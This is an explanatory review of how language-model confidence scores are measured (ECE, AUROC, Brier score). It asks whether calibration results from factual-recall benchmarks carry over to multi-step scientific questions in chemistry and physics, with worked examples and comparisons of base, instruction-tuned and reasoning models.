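# Do calibration and uncertainty methods that work on factual recall also work on scientific questions?

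## What calibration means and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. People now ask these models about almost every subject, and wrong answers read as fluently as right ones. To help users judge how far to trust an answer, researchers have developed methods that assign it a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 given as the probability that the answer is correct. They have tested these methods mainly on factual recall questions, which a model can answer by retrieving a stored fact such as a person's birthplace. These tests usually use trivia quizzes and short biographies.

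Chemists often need answers to scientific reasoning questions, which take several steps, each depending on the one before. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* classes problems in stoichiometry, equilibrium and spectroscopy as deductive. These problems require applying known rules to a particular case, and models handle them best by breaking them into explicit steps. If a confidence method has passed its tests on trivia and biographies, can a chemist rely on it for an equilibrium calculation?

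Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, built a set of 2,788 chemistry questions called ChemBench and asked several leading models of the time to rate their confidence of answering correctly from 1 to 5. On questions about the safety of compounds, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a rating of 1.0 for the one question it got right and 4.0 for the six it got wrong. This gives some reason for caution, but it is weak evidence because seven questions are very few, GPT-4 is long out of date, and chemical safety often depends more on specialist facts than on reasoning.

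### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good or bad in two separate respects. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

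Calibration is a property of groups of answers. One wrong answer at 0.9 confidence does not show that a model is poorly calibrated, because about one in ten such answers should be wrong. Calibration is also distinct from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier from the 1990s with a much deeper modern one. The modern network was more accurate but far too confident, while the old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy.

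Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. A method can discriminate well without being calibrated. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives a medical example in which a model puts one patient's risk at 7% and another's at 1%, when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the two patients correctly, but both estimates are far too low. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the reverse case, a model that always gives a score of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the 30% of answers that are wrong.

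Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on how the scores are used. A chemist with 200 answers and time to check 20 needs only a good ranking to find the 20 least trustworthy. But to decide whether an answer with a confidence of 0.9 justifies an expensive synthesis, the chemist needs answers with that score to be correct about 90% of the time.

Terminology in this field varies. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls discrimination "failure prediction", and *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) refers to relative and absolute confidence scores. Papers often use "uncertainty" loosely to mean the opposite of confidence, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) applies "uncertainty" only to the whole spread of answers a model might give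 to a question, and "confidence" only to one particular answer.

"Calibration" can also mean a procedure for correcting scores. In temperature scaling, an engineer divides a network's raw outputs by a single number chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. If a correction raises or lowers scores without changing their order, it may greatly improve calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged. Guo and colleagues state that such corrections assume the questions used for fitting and those encountered later come from the same distribution. That assumption is not guaranteed to hold when a correction fitted on trivia is applied to chemistry questions.

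### The three measures

For every answer $i$, the usual measures require a confidence score $c_i$ and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width (ten in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), a recent example) and sorts the $N$ answers into them by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ the evaluator takes the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and weights the gap between them by the size of the bin:

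$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Perfect calibration gives 0.

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $c^{+}$ for the score of the correct answer and $c^{-}$ for that of the wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

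A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher scores than correct ones, as in the GPT-4 case. The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, refers to a graph of the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the evaluator lowers the score needed for acceptance. The area under this curve equals the probability just given.

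Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists, using one reader's five-point ratings of brain scans from 109 patients. They paired each of the 51 abnormal scans with each of the 58 normal ones, counted a tie as half a success, and obtained an AUROC of 0.893. The rule for ties matters a lot for language models because their written confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more out of 100 on 91% of the items in the main test set. One small model, Gemma 3 1B, gave exactly 100 on 96% of items, and its AUROC was 0.498.

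The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a score of 0 would require full confidence in every correct answer and none in any wrong one. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

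### A worked example

Suppose five out of ten answers have a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and three of these are right.

With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins. In the upper bin, accuracy is 4/5 = 0.8 and confidence is 0.9, a gap of 0.1. In the lower bin, accuracy is 3/5 = 0.6, which equals the confidence, so the gap is 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

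AUROC compares each of the seven correct answers with each of the three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs (four correct at 0.9, two wrong at 0.6) and the lower confidence in 3 (three correct at 0.6, one wrong at 0.9). The other 10 pairs are ties, 4 at 0.9 and 6 at 0.6. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 10 × ½)/21 = 13/21, or about 0.62.

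The squared errors in the upper group are 0.01 for each of the four correct answers and 0.81 for the wrong one. In the lower group they are 0.16 for each of the three correct answers and 0.36 for each of the two wrong ones. They add up to 2.05, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.205. The score has three parts. The largest, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, depends only on overall accuracy. The calibration gap in the upper group adds 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The third part subtracts 0.01 because the scores separate a group that is 80% right from a group that is 60% right.

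A reliability diagram plots the same data with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks perfect calibration. In the example, the point at confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6 lies on the diagonal, and the point at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8 lies a little below it. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence, although Geng and colleagues describe the diagram with the axes swapped, which reverses the reading. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. If 95 of 100 answers were at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.6, with the same accuracies, the two points would not move, but ECE would nearly double to 0.095.

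Changing the scores while leaving the ten answers alone pulls the measures apart:

| Scores given to the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Half the original scores (0.45 and 0.30) | 0.325 | 0.62 | 0.306 |

The method that gives every answer the same score has the best ECE of the three, and the original and halved scores have the same AUROC. Because neither measure is enough on its own, recent papers such as *CALIBER* (2026) report all three measures side by side. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) treats the tension between raising AUROC and lowering ECE as a core difficulty of the field.

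ECE also depends on the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn. Suppose that four of the five answers at 0.6 had been right instead of three. With ten bins, the gap is 0.2 for the answers at 0.6 and 0.1 for those at 0.9, so ECE is 0.15. With only two bins, all ten answers fall in the upper one, where the underconfidence of one group partly cancels the overconfidence of the other, and ECE drops to 0.05. Small samples can also distort ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps, including those due to chance. Even if answers at 0.9 are right 90% of the time, a group of five will contain at least one error in about 41% of cases. Specialist science sets can be small. The short version of ChemBench has 236 questions, or about 24 per bin if they spread evenly over ten bins, and at that size chance alone typically shifts a bin's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

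### Kinds of model and chain-of-thought

Results also depend on the kind of model. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. A reasoning model is trained to write long reasoning before it answers. These written intermediate steps are called chain-of-thought. Instruction-tuned models also produce them on request, for example when Xiong and colleagues told models to "analyze step by step".

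Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested models on 816 short-answer questions in organic chemistry. Three reasoning models answered 50–57% correctly at their highest settings, while models not trained to reason answered 3–7% correctly. A confidence score could be very useful for separating right answers from wrong ones at 50% accuracy, but it adds little at 5%, because rejecting every answer is nearly always right.

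According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning makes calibration worse even where accuracy improves. Chain-of-thought adds other difficulties, because an early mistake can carry through to the final answer and separate attempts can follow different reasoning. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a test of uncertainty methods on English factoid questions, left reasoning models out of its main experiments for these reasons, and cautions that its findings may not hold for other kinds of question.

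Difficulty affects calibration in every kind of model. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models gave more finely graded confidence.

### Where confidence scores come from

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text as it writes them, and their product is the probability of the whole answer. Answer agreement is the share of repeated samples that reach the same final answer. Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words or numbers, such as "80% sure". Developers can train a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations,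 the numbers inside the network as it processes text. For long answers, researchers split the text into claims that can be checked separately and score each one.

These scores can differ for the same model on the same question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that token probabilities may be well calibrated where stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so good calibration in one score is not evidence of good calibration in another.

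### Why recall became the usual test

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, so a chemist cannot rely on such reports to learn how well calibrated a new model is. The evidence comes mostly from academic studies, which have relied on factual recall questions for practical reasons.

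Every measure above requires marking each answer right or wrong, which is easy when answers are short and factual. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2021), an early calibration study, left out free-form answers because a paraphrase of the correct answer is still correct, which made the outputs hard to mark. Recall questions are also plentiful. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025), TriviaQA's questions and answers come from trivia websites, Natural Questions uses short answers that annotators found in Wikipedia pages, and PopQA's questions were generated from entries in the Wikidata database. A typical TriviaQA question is about the title of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography, which anyone can check in an encyclopedia.

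In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) still treat short-answer questions as a standard setting for comparing methods, and use TriviaQA along with generated biographies. Some newer work tests both recall and science. *When Words Fall Short* reports results on two recall sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

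## How recall questions and scientific questions differ

A model can get a question about a person's life wrong in only a few ways. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

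Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSICS*, collected 1,034 open-ended problems from the exams that physics students take to qualify for PhD research. One problem concerns a capacitor made of two concentric metal spheres with radii $a$ and $b$, carrying charges $Q$ and $-Q$. One insulating material fills half of the gap between them and a second material fills the other half. Their permittivities, which describe how each material responds to an electric field, are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The student must find the capacitance, the charge that the device stores per volt. A short solution has four steps:

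1. Each material fills one hemisphere, so the electric field runs along the boundary between them and has the same strength on both sides. In both halves it is $E = A/r^2$, for some constant $A$.
2. Gauss's law links the field through a closed surface to the charge inside. Here it gives $2\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)A = Q$, which fixes $A$.
3. Adding up the field from $a$ to $b$ gives the voltage, $V = A(b-a)/(ab)$.
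4. Capacitance is charge divided by voltage, so $C = 2\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\,ab/(b-a)$.

| Source of error | Birthday | Capacitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The model never learned the date | The model does not know Gauss's law |
| Confused fact | It gives someone else's date | It recalls the formula for a capacitor with one material |
| Misread question | It takes the person for a namesake | It treats the materials as inner and outer layers |
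| Wrong method | – | It assumes that the charge splits evenly between the halves |
| Slip in one step | – | It uses the area of a whole sphere for each half, which doubles the answer |
| Unit error | – | It enters centimetres as metres, which makes the answer 100 times too large |
| False premise carried forward | – | A wrong $A$ in step 2 spoils the voltage and the capacitance |

Studies of wrong answers have found most of these errors. For *UGPhysics* (2025), a set of undergraduate physics problems, human annotators examined 100 wrong answers from OpenAI's o1-mini and found mainly flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge. *PhysElite* (2026), which covers olympiad-level physics, has separate error categories for misread set-ups, wrong laws, algebraic slips and numerical mistakes such as bad unit conversions. Zhao and colleagues found that when a mid-ranked model misread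 a figure, the mistake often led to wrong answers in several parts of the same problem.

The mix of errors changes as models improve. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. Weaker models mostly applied the wrong physics. The strongest usually had the physics right, but sometimes miscalculated or answered a different question. They also sometimes made recall errors within these reasoning problems, substituting a familiar textbook result for the one the problem required.

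A solver can also check a derived answer in ways that don't work for a birthday. If both halves of the capacitor hold the same material, the correct formula reduces to the standard one for a spherical capacitor, $4\pi\varepsilon\,ab/(b-a)$. An answer twice as large fails this check, but a solver who splits the charge evenly and then averages the two unequal voltages gets a wrong formula that passes it.

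These differences matter for confidence scores. When a model does not know a date, it may give different dates on repeated attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did, and this variation is a sign that it does not know. A model that applies the wrong law could reach the same wrong formula every time, without that warning. However, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors at the decisive points of an answer mostly vary from sample to sample, so how often models repeat a wrong method has to be measured.

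### Why errors on arbitrary facts follow frequency

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no rule can derive it from other facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must get some of these facts wrong even if its training data contains no errors. The minimum error rate is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

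The proof starts by estimating how many facts the training data missed. Suppose the data contain $n$ statements of people's birthdays. If you pick one at random, no other statement gives the same person's birthday if that birthday appears exactly once. The fraction of statements whose birthday appears only once therefore estimates the chance that the next birthday statement someone writes will be new to the model. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

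A base model learns to match the distribution of real text, so it should give birthday statements that weren't in its training data about as much total probability as they have in real text. But it has no way to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. Each person has one true birthday and 364 possible false ones, so nearly all of this probability falls on false dates.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

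$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. If $s$ is 20% for a billion birthday examples and the model is perfectly calibrated, the second and third terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the model must be wrong at least about 19% of the time.

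The calibration in this theorem concerns the probabilities a model gives to whole answers, checked at a single threshold, which is a weaker requirement than a low ECE. A model can avoid the bound by being miscalibrated. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches real text poorly and so has a large $\delta$. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an experiment in which deliberate miscalibration concentrated probability on well-learned facts and reduced false statements.

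Frequency also matters for facts that appear more than once. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that accuracy on TriviaQA and similar datasets rose with the number of training documents that mention both the question's subject and the answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo, an open model, recalled it correctly.

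The effect persists in larger models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32. The argument about facts that appear only once does not explain this gap well, because most references appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another cause of invented references, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models can recall papers with fewer citations.

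Recent evidence suggests that models can store most rare facts from Wikipedia and still often fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the missing name or date and letting it continue, and recall by asking plain questions without the passage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. Of the stored facts, it could recall 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall of the obscure facts by 20 percentage points and of the popular ones by 11. These results do not contradict the theorem, since Wikipedia facts probably appear more than once in training data.

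### Answers that follow from rules

Kalai and Vempala exclude what they call systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523. This comparison may not have appeared in a model's training data, but the model can get it right by learning how numbers work. Similarly, the capacitance for a particular pair of radii may not appear in any training text, but a model that can apply Gauss's law can still derive it. How often an answer appeared in training therefore does not set a minimum error rate when the answer can be derived.

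Models do get such answers wrong, but for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues explain the difference by saying that V3 is a poor model for this task. They add that models also make errors on problems that need too much computation.

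The frequency argument still applies to the arbitrary facts in a science problem. For example, no student can derive the measured rate constant of an obscure reaction from general principles in an exam. A model that recalls the wrong value will get the answer wrong even if every later step is right.

### The arithmetic of dependent steps

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, errors at different steps are independent and no error gets repaired, the chance that all $t$ steps are right is $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula as a starting point. For ten steps at 95% each,

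$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Each step depends on the result of the one before. The independence assumption applies only to errors, meaning that a mistake in step 3 doesn't change the chance of a new mistake in step 4. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that ten steps are all correct is about 90%. At 95% per step, the chance of having made no mistakes falls below half at the fourteenth step.

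A model that gave 95% confidence to each step and also to the final answer would be overconfident by 35 percentage points. A birthday question has only one step, so this error would not arise.

Real chains of reasoning depart from the formula for several reasons, one of which is that errors cluster. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on the half of the problems it understands well, and 91% on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but its chance of getting ten steps right is 90% on the first half and 39% on the second, or about 65% overall. Clustering concentrates the errors in fewer answers, so more answers have none.

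Errors also cluster within a single answer. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The higher rate makes recovery harder, but it does not make a flawless chain less likely, because it applies only after a chain already contains an error.

Accuracy per step can also fall as a task goes on, which makes overall accuracy lower than an estimate that assumes it stays constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total, one word at a time. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step. At a constant 99% per step, its accuracy would have been 86% after 15 steps, but it fell below 50%. Models made more new errors when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

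Self-correction can reduce the errors that accumulate over many steps. If a model that gets 95% of steps right corrected one in five of its errors, its accuracy per step would rise to 96%, and its chance of getting ten steps right in a row would rise from 60% to 66%. The evidence that models do this without outside help is mixed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, cites a well-known finding that unaided self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. It also cites a comparison of three older models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 27% of its errors and the strongest corrected 17%.

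The result also depends on what counts as a step. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), the average response to a GPQA question was 2,403 tokens long. If every token carried an independent 0.1% risk of ruining the answer, only 9% of responses that long would be correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* rejects this kind of estimate because only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context and the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. The figure of 95% per step is also only an illustration. In Sinha and colleagues' test, GPT-5, a model from 2025, could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula, that implies about 99.99% per step, although adding a two-digit number is an easier step than choosing the right law for a capacitor.

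Finally, an answer can be right even when a reasoning step is wrong. Liu and colleagues found models reaching correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. Multiple choice makes this more common. If a model reasoned flawlessly on 60% of four-option questions and picked at random whenever its reasoning failed, it would answer 70% correctly on average.

### Four changes in one

A move from trivia to science can change the topic, the reasoning required, the answer format and the difficulty, and papers often treat these as one change. "In what year was Jane Austen born?" (1775) requires recall. "What is the atomic mass of tungsten?" (183.84) changes the topic but still requires only recall. "How many grams of tungsten does 10 g of tungsten trioxide contain?" (7.93) adds reasoning, because the model must recall the chemical formula, add up atomic masses, form a ratio and multiply.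 Offering four numbers to choose from in the tungsten trioxide question changes the format. Replacing Austen with a little-known novelist of the same period makes the first question harder without adding a reasoning step.

The format of a question can change results even when the fact is the same. Calderon and colleagues asked about the same facts in both directions, for example where a band first played and which band first played there. GPT-5 could recall 83% of the facts in the direction that matched the source text and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice options, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones. Grading a numerical answer requires a tolerance, which Zhao and colleagues set at 1%. A paragraph-length answer can be partly right, so it has no single label of correct or wrong.

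Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, and questions that demand more reasoning are not always harder. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 69% of questions on a hard subset of GPQA, a science set, but only 30% on SimpleQA, a recall set. Michael and colleagues found that models tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks, so if a method has a higher ECE on one set than on another, the cause may be difficulty alone.

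The main datasets differ in all four respects. Müller and colleagues place MMLU, SciQ and ARC-Easy in a tier for recall and single-step reasoning, ARC-Challenge in a multi-step tier, and SciBench and GPQA in a high-complexity tier. The table lists these datasets in the same order.

| Dataset | Topic | Reasoning demand | Answer format | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | Recall | Short text | Quiz |
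| SimpleQA | General knowledge | Recall | Short text | Hard by design |
| Biography sets | People | Recall of many facts | Paragraphs | Depends on the person's fame |
| SciQ | Science | Mostly recall | Multiple choice or short text | School |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | Mostly recall | Yes/no, short text, list or paragraph | Specialist |
| MMLU | 57 subjects, including sciences | Mostly recall, some calculation | Multiple choice | School to professional |
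| ARC-Easy | Science | Recall or one step | Multiple choice | School |
| ARC-Challenge | Science | Some questions need several steps | Multiple choice | School |
| SciBench | Physics, chemistry, mathematics | Several dependent steps | Number | University |
| GPQA | Biology, physics, chemistry | Several dependent steps | Multiple choice | Graduate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Many subjects | Mixed | Multiple choice or short text | Expert |

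SciQ and much of MMLU cover scientific topics but mostly test recall. For example, one SciQ question is about which type of organism people use to make cheese and yogurt. A model answers it much as it would answer a question about Jane Austen, by retrieving a fact that appears in many texts. MMLU's anatomy and virology questions are often similar, although its physics and mathematics questions can require calculation. Good results on SciQ therefore show that a confidence method works on a new topic, but they are little evidence that it works on questions that require reasoning. The same limit applies to BioASQ. Biomedical experts write its questions and take the answers from research articles, so the facts are specialised, but many of the questions require only the name of a gene or a drug.

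SciBench and GPQA are more like the capacitor problem. SciBench has 869 university-level problems that require formulas, units and several equations. GPQA has 448 graduate-level questions that their writers designed to be hard to look up, but its four options allow lucky guesses. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions. Some need long derivations and others depend on an obscure fact, so the average score mixes the two tasks.

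Even question sets that look well matched can differ in more than one respect. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge share a topic, a format and a school level, but the Challenge set consists of questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched text, and the other counted which words occur together. These programs can fail on a question because it needs several steps or because it asks for a fact that few texts state plainly.

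## Confidence from token probabilities

Multiple-choice sets such as ARC-Challenge allow a simple confidence score called the option-letter probability. The evaluator shows a model a question with lettered options and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Suppose A has a probability of 0.05, B 0.60, C 0.10 and D 0.05. The other 0.20 is on tokens that are not option letters. Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.80 gives B a score of 0.75.

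There is good reason to expect this score to be calibrated in a base model, because pretraining penalises the model by $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If B follows a certain kind of question 75% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.75. The format reduces a whole answer to one token, so if the token's probability is calibrated, the answer's is too.

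When a model answers in free text, token probabilities can understate its confidence because they are split among different wordings of the same answer. A model may be certain that George Washington was the first US president and still divide its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer phrasings, so that each wording has a low probability.

### Early results with base models

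The best-known early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They tested four sizes of base model, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many contributors, and on MMLU and three other sets. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the lettered options. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

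Calibration was also good on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for the models. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. So harder questions did not by themselves make the score unreliable in these base models.

A small format change, replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", sharply reduced accuracy and worsened calibration. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help. The probability of an option letter measures how that option compares with the others on the list, not whether it is right.

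Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method called P(True) to score free-text answers. The model first writes an answer. It then receives a new prompt with the question and the proposed answer, and labels the answer (A) true or (B) false. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Because the judgement is again a single token, different wordings of the same answer no longer split the probability.

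They tried P(True) on TriviaQA, arithmetic, computer code and GSM8K, school-level mathematics problems for which the models wrote out full solutions. With the largest model, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. But without examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Adding up to 20 examples of judged answers improved calibration more than AUROC.

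Those examples came from the same test set as the questions. A chemist who wanted similar calibration on equilibrium problems would therefore need equilibrium answers that someone had already graded, since examples from a trivia quiz might not produce it.

P(True) also improved when the prompt showed five of the model's own attempts before asking whether one of them was correct. The gain was large on the short-answer tasks but smaller on GSM8K and code, where answers are long and have several steps. This suggested early on that improvements found on short answers may shrink on longer ones.

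Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong more easily than their own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a newer finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. A P(True) score therefore depends partly on who appears to have written the answer.

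### Why training after pretraining can spoil the score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known. On a subset of MMLU, the ECE of GPT-4's option-letter probabilities rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after further training with human feedback.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in a short test of their own and gave a reason for it: reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. A small calculation shows how. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, B is right on 60% of some group of questions and C on the other 40%. Pretraining favours a probability of 0.6 for B. Now suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. A model that picks B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time earns an average of

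$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

while a model that always picks B earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of B towards 1, although B is still right only 60% of the time. The answers get slightly better and the confidence score gets much worse. Real instruction tuning is more complicated, because it also includes imitation of written examples and rewards based on human preferences.

### A comparison of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

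Müller and colleagues tested how far this problem extends to science. Their first experiment covered up to 20 open-weight models released between 2024 and August 2025 by OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Google. They gave each model about 25,000 questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA.

The prompt gave three solved examples and asked for a letter with no explanation. Base and instruction-tuned models answered immediately, while reasoning models wrote out their reasoning first. The confidence score was the highest of the four letters' probabilities after they were scaled to add up to 1.

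Expected calibration error rose with the amount of reasoning the questions required, and was substantially higher on GSM8K and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues concluded that token probabilities can be reliable for recall but become overconfident when a question needs reasoning.

In most model families, instruction tuning usually concentrated nearly all the probability on one option, whereas the base models had spread it over several. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation. A few Mistral models were exceptions. The effect on ECE was less consistent, with some models losing much more calibration than others.

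Reasoning models fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral were polarised like the instruction-tuned models. Qwen3's reasoning model and two DeepSeek-R1 models were largely free of this polarisation and were better calibrated. According to Müller and colleagues, the reasoning in the better-calibrated group seemed to compare several options and include relevant facts, while the reasoning in the other group appeared to focus on one option.

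A closer look at what the score measures after reasoning helps to explain the difference. Write $r$ for one possible reasoning text. The model's overall probability of answering B is

$$\Pr(B \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid \text{question})\,\Pr(B \mid \text{question}, r)$$

An evaluator who generates a single reasoning text sees only the last factor, the probability of the answer letter given that text. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at the capacitor problem end with "so the answer is B" and 40% with "so the answer is C", and the matching letter then follows with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of B is about 0.6, but the evaluator reads 0.99 in every attempt, including those that end in C, because the letter repeats a conclusion already stated in the text. If the reasoning ends with two options still open, the letter's probability can reflect some of that uncertainty.

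The two groups divide by provider rather than by size or architecture, so Müller and colleagues suspect that training methods explain the difference. The DeepSeek models give this idea some support, because both had less polarised scores even though DeepSeek made one from a Llama model and the other from a Qwen model.

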